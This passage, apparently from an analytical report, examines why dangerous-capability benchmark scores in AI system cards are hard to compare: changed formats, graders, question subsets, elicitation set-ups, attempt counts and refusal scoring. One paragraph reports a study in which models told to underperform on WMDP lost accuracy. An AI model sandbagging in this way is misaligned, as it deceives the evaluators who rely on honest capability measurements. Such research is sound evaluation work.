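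Irregular, the outside firm, reported more modest results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's test of real software and hardware, including some that involved unknown flaws in browsers and phones. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The set-up may explain the difference, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The targets also differed. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the card describes successes against two, so the Critical finding required judgement as well as scores. An outsider could not have reproduced that judgement from Astra's perfect ExploitBench score alone.

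### What has become of Cybench, LAB-Bench and VCT

In 2025 the public biology tests in different companies' reports still overlapped. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published between April and June of that year. "ChemBio" is short for chemical and biological. The three reports contained these benchmarks:

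| Report | Public tests | Private and contractor-built tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | VCT, ProtocolQA (open-ended) | Long-form biorisk questions, tacit knowledge and troubleshooting |
| Claude Opus 4 | VCT, four LAB-Bench families | Long-form virology, bioweapons knowledge, creative biology, short computational biology tasks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT, three LAB-Bench families, WMDP | None |

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a published set of multiple-choice questions. All three companies used VCT and ProtocolQA, though not always in the same format. No private test appeared in more than one report.

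The method requires a private benchmark score to set beside the public ones, and Google's row has none. All the benchmarks in the Gemini report came from outside the company, so a reader could place Gemini 2.5 Pro on a public scale but could not use it as a reference model. Reed and colleagues looked only at benchmarks, so their finding does not cover other kinds of testing at Google.

By autumn 2026, OpenAI's use of the older tests had changed:

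- **Cybench** is not among the six automated cyber tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI has also retired its own capture-the-flag exercises, which strong models had saturated. The newer tests involve real browsers, operating systems and other software instead of contest puzzles.
- **LAB-Bench** remains only through ProtocolQA Open-Ended. OpenAI lists no other family from it, and none from LABBench2.
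- **VCT** remains in its multiple-response form. The GPT-6 Astra card also contains SecureBio's results on VCT and VCT-v2.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published on October 30, 2026, keeps ProtocolQA Open-Ended, VCT and TroubleshootingBench. It has no section for the tacit knowledge test, which OpenAI had been considering retiring, but it has one for a test of biorisk knowledge. OpenAI also tested the model on medicinal chemistry and genomics.

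OpenAI still uses WMDP, but for a different purpose. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI used it to study whether a model can hide its knowledge. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. WMDP is not on OpenAI's list of tests for either biology threshold, though a reader collecting public scores could mistake the 84.8% for threshold evidence.

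### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard that readers can use to judge how much information a card gives about each test. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and they compare the standard to the reporting guidelines that medical researchers follow for clinical trials. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups.

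| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are, and who or what grades them |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, active safeguards and techniques used |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score and the number of runs |
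| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they took the test |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would show the conclusion to be wrong |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so normally at most 23 apply to a single test. Three are for tests that people grade and another three are for tests that a model grades. There are also separate criteria for tests with and without a human baseline.

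McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A poor test with full documentation would do well on it. Good reporting still helps outsiders, because it lets them see that the test is poor.

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the three 2025 reports. For each benchmark, they judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. For most benchmarks, two of them did this independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and invited the companies' safety teams to object before the judgments were final. The procedure was careful, but all three also helped write STREAM, so the study is not an outside test of whether the standard has the right criteria.

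| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test (LAB-Bench) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests (VCT and WMDP) | 5 of 19 |

The o3 figures show that documentation can vary within one report, and here the public test was better documented. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so their low scores are not failures to comply with it. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time. Reed and colleagues note that some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or had included too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

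The reports did better collectively than individually. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly met the criterion, and for eight, at least one fully met it, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others. On VCT, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of VCT. Google's own chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with people.

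No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three, each of which bears on a different premise of the outsider's argument. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation, which readers need to check that two developers ran a public test in comparable ways. None printed an example question, which would help readers judge whether a private test measures the same skill as a public one. None stated concretely what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion, so readers could not tell how much any single score mattered.

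The GPT-6 Astra card goes some way towards the last of these, since each of its biology tests for High and Critical has a numerical threshold. But OpenAI does not state how many tests a model would have to fail before the company stopped treating it as High. OpenAI also says in general terms that it tried a variety of elicitation methods, but gives little detail about the prompts or number of attempts behind its four High scores.

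### A private test with 33 questions

Reed and colleagues use a test from the Claude Opus 4 report to show what readers lose when a report doesn't include an example. The private test, "Bioweapons knowledge questions", has 33 questions. Anthropic described it as covering biological weapons and particular steps in making them.

A reader cannot tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan. The questions might have had one clear answer each or been open-ended, and a good answer might have been a general summary or a detailed technical explanation. A high score would be far more worrying if the questions required detailed planning than if the answers were in a textbook.

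The missing information matters just as much to someone trying to predict the score from a public test. WMDP would probably be the best guide if the questions asked for facts, but VCT or ProtocolQA might be better if they asked the model to solve practical problems.

The small number of questions also makes the scores imprecise. If a model answers 23 of the 33 correctly (70%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 83%, assuming the questions are a random sample of those Anthropic might have asked. Two models whose scores differ by 10 points could easily be equally able, and no public benchmark could reliably predict which would score higher.

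Reed and colleagues suggest printing one example question, with sensitive parts blacked out if necessary. This would show the format and level of detail without contaminating the other 32 questions.

### Withheld details and third-party attestation

Developers give more specific reasons for some omissions. OpenAI withheld the product names and technical details from GPT-6.2 Astra's browser and operating system trials because some affected systems might still lack a fix. This reason should no longer apply once the makers have repaired the flaws. OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of Astra without safeguards would offer ideas for new biological threats. It released only their overall verdict that the model was weak at this kind of task. Turner quotes the company's explanation that publishing the findings could itself draw attention to harmful ideas,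 a reason that may never expire.

Developers sometimes do not identify the model. The section on unreleased models in Anthropic's August risk report refers to one of them only as "Model 2".

For details that are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend third-party attestation, a statement in the card from an independent body that has seen the details. When a developer said it had left something out for security reasons, Reed and colleagues scored the missing element as reported only if the card included such a statement.

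An attestation can assure readers that a test exists and that someone independent found it sound. It does not let them run the test on another model, and they have to trust the body that signed it. The attestation would help them more if that body also stated how closely the private questions resemble a named public test.

For the outside assessments in OpenAI's cards, SecureBio and Irregular mostly run their own tests on OpenAI's models. This provides independent evidence about the models but does not validate OpenAI's private tests. Outside reviewers may also have little time. According to SecureBio's account of GPT-6.2 Astra, it received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and received updated versions of the model on November 6. It submitted its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

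## One benchmark name, several different tests

The outsider's argument first assumes that two cards report scores on the same public test, but a shared name does not guarantee this. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 55.5% on SecureBio's virology test. Fifteen months earlier it had published a score of 59% for o1, a much older model, under the same test name. Sol scored lower because OpenAI had switched to a harder answer format in between.

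It is hard to say how common such mismatches are. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. It files each score by benchmark name, exact subset of questions and scoring rule, because results that share a name often differ in the other two. Among 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same metric, 94 (52%) contained scores that differed by more than 5%. But among all pairings of a model and a benchmark with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% showed such a gap. Some of the gaps will come from sampling error or differences in prompting, so neither figure is a rate of mismatched versions.

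Versions of the tests in system cards differ in six main ways:

| What differs | Test | The versions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | VCT | Pick one answer, or pick every true statement |
| Question subset | CVE-Bench | All 40 challenges, or the 34 that OpenAI ran |
| Images | VCT | All 322 questions, or the 101 without an image |
| Grader | SEC-bench Pro | The public grader, or OpenAI's more accurate one |
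| Scoring metric | ExploitBench | Credit for each step shown, or full credit for reaching the goal |
| Question revisions | VCT | 350 questions, or 322 |

### How a VCT format hid the gap between o1 and o3

OpenAI ran the virology test with single-choice questions for its *o3 and o4 mini system card*, published in April 2025. Humans averaged 40% in that format, and every OpenAI model in the comparison scored higher, including the older GPT-4o. Both o1 and o3 scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory.

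SecureBio published its recommended multiple-response format after the card came out. Reed and colleagues point out that o1 scored 35% in this format and o3 scored 44%.

The single-choice version may have been saturated, meaning stronger models could no longer pull ahead on it. A score of 59% seems low for that, but saturation could happen there if many of the remaining questions had disputed answers or were far too hard for both models.

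The scoring rule may also explain part of the difference. With five statements per question and independent errors, o1's 35% would correspond to judging about 81% of statements correctly, and o3's 44% to about 85%. All-or-nothing scoring turns this four-point advantage into a nine-point one. Single-choice scoring does not magnify small advantages like this, because a model gets the point for picking the best answer even if it would have misjudged two of the other options.

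Sampling error can also hide a small advantage. With 350 questions, the difference between two scores near 59% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points, or somewhat less if both models tend to miss the same questions. The tie is therefore not good evidence that the models were equal. By the same calculation, the nine-point gap in the harder format is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

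The o3 card used an early VCT with a slightly different set of questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. Still, an outsider would have predicted the same private result for o1 and o3 from the single-choice scores, but a better result for o3 from SecureBio's scores.

The summary tables in OpenAI's cards for o3 and GPT-6 Astra both list "Multimodal troubleshooting virology" and describe it as "MCQ" (multiple-choice questions). These labels don't make the format clear, so readers have to find it in the text below. OpenAI uses a clearer name, "Multi-select virology troubleshooting", for what appears to be the same test in its GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card.

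OpenAI also changed the questions. The GPT-5.6 card describes a set of 350, while the GPT-6 Astra card describes a set of 322, the number in SecureBio's published version. The nearly equal scores of Sol (55.5%) and Astra (55.78%) may therefore come from different sets. If OpenAI only removed 28 of the 350 questions, Sol's score on the other 322 could be anything from 51.6% to 60.3%, depending on how many of the 28 it got right. SecureBio provides a better comparison because it tested both models itself. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives Sol a score of about 54%. OpenAI quotes SecureBio's figure for Astra as 57.8%, which excludes questions the model refused.

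Scores can also differ in whether they include questions with images. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, it charted the model's results on the text-only questions separately from its 52.0% on the full set. A model that cannot process images can take only the text-only questions, so its score shouldn't be compared with another model's score on all 322 questions. The text-only score is also less precise. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about ten points on the 101 text-only questions, compared with five or six on the full set.

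### Human baselines from another version

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the single-choice format, under the name VMQA. Reed and colleagues disclose in a caption that the expert score they set beside Google's result came from the multiple-response version. This mismatch favours the model, because experts averaged 22.1% in the harder multiple-response format, while humans averaged 40% in the single-choice format, according to the o3 card. A model that scored 35% on the single-choice questions would appear to beat the experts, even though it scored below the human average in the same format.

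The conclusion still holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a fairer comparison. It scored 37.6% when SecureBio tested it in the multiple-response format, which put it in the 81st percentile of the virologists.

How o3 compares with human experts on ProtocolQA depends on the version of the test. On the original multiple-choice questions, o3 scored 78% and human experts scored 79%, according to AI Frontiers. On OpenAI's open-ended version, the experts' median score was 42%, and OpenAI found that every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below that, except a helpful-only o3 with web browsing. One system card could therefore accurately describe o3 as level with experts, while another could accurately describe it as worse than the typical expert.

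Most of the fall from 78% to below 42% probably comes from the switch to an open-ended format, since human scores fell by a similar amount. But different people took the two versions, so we can't tell from their scores exactly how much harder the open-ended version is.

OpenAI has also described the 54% threshold on the open-ended version as the "consensus" expert baseline in the o3 card and as the 80th percentile of expert scores in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards. These are different statistics. On the tacit knowledge test, the o3 card gives a consensus baseline of 80% and an 80th percentile of 63%. Unless the two happen to coincide on ProtocolQA, one of OpenAI's labels is wrong.

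Reed and colleagues credit OpenAI with explaining clearly in the o3 card that it had rewritten ProtocolQA. But they complain that for VCT, OpenAI named the single-choice format without explaining how that format might affect the scores.

### Which questions each developer ran

A score on "LAB-Bench" can come from any of several combinations of its eight families. These are the families that Reed and colleagues found in the three reports from spring 2025:

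| Family | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Open-ended | Yes | Yes |
| SeqQA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning Scenarios | No | Yes | Yes |
| FigQA | No | Yes | No |
| LitQA2, SuppQA, TableQA, DbQA | No | No | No |

A reader can compare Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three families they share, but an overall average would be misleading, even if both companies calculated it the same way. Going by the public question counts, SeqQA would make up 81% of the questions in Google's three families and 65% of those in Anthropic's four.

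Developers also move benchmark families between chapters. Anthropic put its "LAB-Bench subset", which included FigQA, among the biological risk evaluations in the Claude Opus 4 card, but listed FigQA with the general capability benchmarks in the Claude Opus 4.5 card, next to tests of mathematics and web browsing. Someone who read only the chapter on biological risk would miss a public score that both cards may share.

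Like Cybench, OpenAI's cyber tests for o3 and GPT-5.6 included capture-the-flag tasks from public contests. But OpenAI chose the tasks itself, so the results are not Cybench scores, even if some of the tasks are the same. The o3 set had more than 100 challenges at high-school, college and professional level, and o3 solved 59% of the professional ones. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used 63 harder challenges, and Sol scored 96.7%.

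OpenAI picked the 63 challenges because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. This makes the set harder, but it also biases comparisons against that model. Another company's model of equal ability would probably fail on somewhat different tasks, so it would do better on this set than GPT-5.3-Codex.

Developers sometimes leave out tasks for practical reasons. CVE-Bench asks models to find and exploit weaknesses in web applications, and OpenAI ran only 34 of its 40 challenges for GPT-5.6 because it had trouble adapting the test to its own systems. A model that solved 17 of the 34 would have a reported score of 50%, but its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 42.5% to 57.5%. The same arithmetic applies to Cybench, which also has 40 tasks, so readers need the number of tasks run as well as the percentage.

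A model's score can change considerably when the set of challenges changes. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of real software and hardware, Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in July 2026, but the September card for GPT-6 Astra lists Sol at 34 of 226 (15%). If Irregular kept the old challenges and results, Sol must have solved 15 of the 29 new ones, or about half. That is far above its earlier success rate, so either the new challenges were much easier or something else changed too. Astra's success rate of 38% should be compared with Sol's September rate, which makes it about two and a half times as high as Sol's, rather than the four times suggested by the July rate.

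### New graders and new metrics

Scores in two system cards may not be comparable even when the questions are identical. In SEC-bench Pro, a model must find flaws in browser JavaScript engines and submit a demonstration of each. OpenAI tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same May 2026 version, which covers 183 flaws.

For Sol, OpenAI used the benchmark's public grader, which tests the demonstration on several builds of the software to see whether it triggers the intended flaw. OpenAI later found that this grader was too inaccurate at tracing failures to their cause, and that its errors capped scores. For Astra, it added a second AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant code makes the demonstration fail. OpenAI reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. Until other testers adopt it, a company that uses the public grader may report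 a lower score for an equally capable model.

OpenAI changed how it scores ExploitBench between the GPT-5.6 card and the Astra card. The test has 41 known flaws, and for each one a grader looks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is full control over what the program runs. Each model gets five attempts at each flaw. In the GPT-5.6 card, a model's score for a flaw was the share of the 16 signs it had shown in any attempt. In the Astra card, a model that gains full control in any attempt gets full credit, even if it skipped some of the earlier signs.

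For example, a model that reaches the goal directly and shows only 12 of the 16 signs would score 75% for that flaw under the old formula and 100% under the new one. Astra's perfect score therefore doesn't mean it showed all 16 signs for every flaw. OpenAI says the new formula and updates to its test infrastructure together raise scores slightly.

The new formula is closer to the one on ExploitBench's public leaderboard. OpenAI's latest scores are therefore easier to compare with those of testers who use the leaderboard's formula, but harder to compare with its own July scores. Anthropic also reports ExploitBench results, so outsiders comparing the two companies' models should first check that both used the same formula.

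Private tests change as well. OpenAI's test of viral-vector packaging used 1,000 unseen sequences in the GPT-5.6 card and 1,100 in the Astra card. Sol's result is 0.529 in both, so this change seems harmless. But outsiders can rarely check this, and an undetected change in a private test would spoil a prediction as easily as a change in a public test.

### ABC-Bench: one benchmark under several names

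Readers can also miss a shared test because its parts appear under separate names. Cards from 2025 reported results on tasks called "Fragment Design", "Screening Evasion" and "Liquid Handling Robot". In June 2026 SecureBio published all three as one benchmark in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, these were the tasks in cards from both Anthropic and OpenAI, including those for Claude 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so the two companies' biology tests overlapped more than readers could easily have known.

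In each task, an AI agent works on a computer with software tools, and a program grades the result from 0 to 1. The agent gets partial credit for each criterion it meets, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that it completed the task half of the time. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* also states what a score of 1 requires on each task.

The paper also reports baselines from expert biologists, who had at least two years of Python programming experience and either a PhD or equivalent industry experience. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI assistance.

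| Task | Experts | Expert mean | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 | Refused over 90% of attempts |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.93 |

These baselines let readers reinterpret the old results. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.39 on Screening Evasion is well above the expert mean of 0.22, though it would look like a failure without that comparison. The score is only at the 54th percentile, because about six of the 13 experts did at least as well. The other experts must have scored very low to bring the mean down so far. Excluding attempts that the model refused, every model that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median expert on all three tasks.

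The baselines probably understate what experts can do. All three tasks require code, and some experts lost points through programming errors. Liu and colleagues say that for two of the tasks, a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. SecureBio thinks Screening Evasion is probably the more relevant comparison for biosecurity, because it depends more on biological creativity and experts were most competitive on it.

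A score in a 2025 card may also be on a different scale from the scores in the paper, since the prompts or grading may have changed before publication. Liu and colleagues reran two models from that year, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so readers can use the new results directly for those models. On Screening Evasion, however, Opus 4 refused too often to produce a usable score.

### Harder versions and conversions between them

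Developers can reasonably reply that the newer versions are better tests. The open-ended ProtocolQA is closer to laboratory work than the original, because someone with a failed experiment has no list of answers to choose from. The multiple-response VCT separated o1 from o3 when the single-choice version did not. A developer that kept an inferior test only for comparability with old scores would learn less about its own model.

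That is a good reason to change a test, but it doesn't make old and new scores comparable. A developer can improve the test and still allow comparison by running at least a few models on both versions and publishing the results. Running another version of a question-and-answer test costs little compared with training a model. OpenAI did something similar in the Astra card when it reported results from two biology tests one last time before retiring them.

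A harder version of a test does not always separate models better. The best o3 result on the open-ended ProtocolQA in April 2025 was between 42% and 54%. Fifteen months later, Sol scored 43.5%. The set-ups differed, since that o3 was a helpful-only version with web browsing, but these scores show little of the progress that models made on other biology tests.

A reader can convert scores from one version of a benchmark to another if the developer changed only the scoring formula or the selection of questions. To do so, the reader needs the results for each question, not just an average. A reader who knew which of the 16 signs Sol had shown for each ExploitBench flaw could recalculate its score under the new formula. A reader with the results for each challenge from two CVE-Bench cards could compare the models on the challenges that both had attempted.

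A change of answer format is harder to adjust for, because the models have to answer again. To convert scores from one format to the other, the reader needs several models that took both versions and whose scores cover a wide range. Even then, the conversion may be imprecise. On VCT, o1 and o3 both scored 59% in the single-choice format but 35% and 44%, respectively, in the multiple-response format, so no formula based on the single-choice score alone could get both right. Laurent and colleagues found that scores dropped by 26 to 46 points between LAB-Bench and its successor, depending on the model and the family. Subtracting the midpoint, 36, from an old score could give an estimate that is ten points too high or too low.

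Dividing each score by the human average for the same format doesn't make the two versions of VCT comparable. o1 and o3 both scored about 1.5 times the human average on the single-choice questions, but on the multiple-response questions o1 scored 1.6 times the average and o3 twice the average. The adjusted single-choice scores therefore miss most of the difference between the two models. The method also works only if equally skilled people took both versions.

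Scores on VCT and VCT-v2 look more comparable. SecureBio ran GPT-6 Astra on both and got 57.8% and 57.7%, respectively. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about the same on both versions. For models of roughly this strength, a reader can probably treat the two scores as interchangeable. Weaker models may have relied more on the shortcuts that SecureBio tried to remove, so their scores could differ between the versions.

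## Elicitation, model versions and refusals

The second premise of the outsider's argument is that both developers drew out their models' abilities in comparable ways and tested comparable versions. Even with identical questions and scoring, a different set-up can change a score greatly. In ARC-AGI-3, a public test of general reasoning, the model plays simple turn-based games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

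The "Standard" scaffold is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The "Provider Adapter" uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks.

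| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard scaffold, raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, effort made little difference, though scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for improvement. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences in the Provider Adapter column mean little. For the same reason, it is hard to say why the model on the Standard scaffold did better with no reasoning than with low effort.

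The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without naming the scaffold. A reader who compared that score with another company's Standard score could see a 37-point gap between two equally able models.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard score compares models under one minimal interface, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. The second score is probably more relevant to a threshold evaluation, since someone misusing a model could use those features too.

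### Prompts, tools and budgets

Developers make the same kinds of choices in safety tests. CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, has two prompt settings. The first gives the model a general description of the task, and the second adds a description of the weakness. OpenAI used the first for GPT-5.6 and withheld the applications' source code. Another developer could run the same 34 challenges with the second prompt and report a higher score for a weaker model.

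Tools also affect scores, as GPT-5.2's results on LABBench2 with and without them showed. Hardware can differ between two cards from the same company. In OpenAI's test of viral-vector packaging, the model had a computer with a GPU in July 2026 but only a CPU in September. Unless OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the September machine, the nearly equal scores of Sol (0.529) and Astra (0.528) come from different hardware.

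The ExploitGym setup also changed between those two cards. In July, OpenAI stopped each run after two or six hours. In September, it replaced the time limit with a token cap and moved to an updated version of the test that stays offline throughout. Readers can compare Sol and Astra within the September card, which shows both on one chart, but shouldn't compare Astra's September result with Sol's July one.

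Instead of relying on single scores, OpenAI plotted GPT-5.6's performance at each level of reasoning effort for many of its tests. Readers can use these curves to compare two models at the same effort and see whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. The card's text mostly gives only the highest score on each curve, such as Sol's 55.5% on VCT, and other people are likely to copy that figure.

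No fixed correction can convert a low-effort score into a high-effort one, because models gain different amounts from extra thinking. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that the Claude models rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum on FrontierCode Diamond, a coding test. GPT-5.5 stayed between 5% and 6% at every level, so the gap between the two companies' models grew from about six points to about 25. No fixed correction works for scaffolds either. On Cybench in 2024, a change of scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and lowered GPT-4o's.

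Testers also differ in whether they help a model past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. The agent succeeded after one avoidable intervention, which it needed because it had forgotten where some login details were stored. A benchmark that allowed no help could have recorded the same run as a failure.

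### Several attempts at one task

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of failing is 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, its chance of failing *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, this gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts |
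|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 89% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave two OpenAI models ten attempts each at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed it twice and GPT-5.6 Sol seven times. AISI published these counts. If it had reported only whether each model ever succeeded, the two models would have looked equally capable. Ten attempts still leave a lot of uncertainty, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

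The cyber results in OpenAI's July and September cards follow several different rules:

| Test | Tester | Attempts and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI | Average over three attempts |
| SEC-bench Pro (July) | OpenAI | One attempt |
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | Progress combined over five attempts |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | One attempt, and at least one success in four |
| Simulated networks | AISI | Number of successes in ten |
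| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | At least one success, and the average |

Readers need to know how the tester combined the attempts as well as how many there were. OpenAI's five attempts at ExploitBench can only raise the score. Anthropic also used five trials for the coding scores in its June 2026 card, according to Digital Applied, but it averaged them.

On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, the gap between Astra and Sol depends on how success is measured. Astra solved nine scenarios at least once, one and a half times as many as Sol, which solved six. Astra's average success rate was 59%, more than twice Sol's 27%.

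The formula does not reliably convert between single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that Sol solved 55.9% of the SRE-Bench challenges with one attempt and 68.7% with four. From the single-attempt score, the formula predicts 96% for four attempts.

The formula applies to a single task, and it fails here because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the others. Its average is 50% however many attempts it gets, but the formula would predict 94% for four attempts. Sol seems to have been closer to this case than to one in which every challenge was equally hard. A reader needs the success rate on each task to convert between the two kinds of score.

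The rule a developer should use depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed needs only one success. OpenAI says it measures consistency on CVE-Bench because repeated attempts cost money and defenders may detect them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that one success under favourable conditions shows that something is possible but is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They recommend also reporting the success rate for a given budget, or over many attempts.

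### Which version the developer tested

During training, Anthropic takes snapshots of a model and makes a helpful-only version. For the finished model, it uses Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1, which has more safeguards, to measure what ordinary users experience. It labels each result.

Safeguards can lower scores even on harmless tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. The two models have identical weights, so none of the gap reflects a difference in ability.

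An independent tester's results may come from more than one model. paddo writes that users complained in July that the earlier Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside benchmarking firm found that the model was unchanged, but that a safety classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A public score from that period would partly measure Opus 4.8, while a private score from Anthropic's own tests might not.

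SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the model version matters much more on some tests than on others. SecureBio tested variants with the same checkpoint but different safeguards. On VCT, four of them scored between about 59% and 62%, excluding refused questions. On a task about screening DNA orders, an early variant without the outer layer of safety classifiers refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that also lacked the classifiers but refused every request, so a label such as "classifiers off" would not distinguish the two.

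A helpful-only version of a model can score lower than the released version. On OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold in biology, the helpful-only Astra did slightly better than the released model on two and slightly worse on the one for the protein SHP2. Removing refusals means training the model differently, which may change other abilities a little. For SHP2, OpenAI put the better of the two results in its table. Reporting the better result is sensible for a safety test, but it gives OpenAI's model two chances where another developer's model may have had one.

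Results for older models can also change between cards. SecureBio's ReproBAIT measures how well an agent can rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. In OpenAI's July card, a version of Sol without safeguards scored 85%. In the September card, Sol scored 69% and the helpful-only Astra 83%, with both models scored on the same six tasks. Astra leads by 14 points in that comparison, but would appear slightly worse than Sol to a reader who used Sol's July score.

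### Refusals and the TroubleshootingBench scores

Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct. If refusals received no credit in the first score, the difference of 15.02 percentage points means that Astra refused about 23 of the 156 questions.

The two scores also mark the limits of what Astra could have scored had it answered everything. Let *q* be the share of the refused questions that it would have got right. Its full score would then be

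48.44% + *q* × 15.02%.

Astra's full score would be between 48.44%, if it got every refused question wrong, and 63.46%, if it got every one right. If the refused questions were as hard as the others, *q* would equal Astra's accuracy on the questions it answered, which is 48.44 ÷ 84.98, or 57.0%. The full score would then also be 57.0%.

SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores exclude refused questions, unlike OpenAI's similarly named "refusal-adjusted" scores. SecureBio's method would give Astra 57.0% here. A reader who mistook OpenAI's 63.46% for a refusal-corrected score would overrate Astra by more than six points. They would also calculate that Astra refused 24% of the questions instead of 15%, because its unadjusted score of 48.44% is 24% lower than 63.46%.

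The same calculation for all four of OpenAI's High tests gives:

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Share refused | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 7.3% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 4.0% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 26.7% | 80% |
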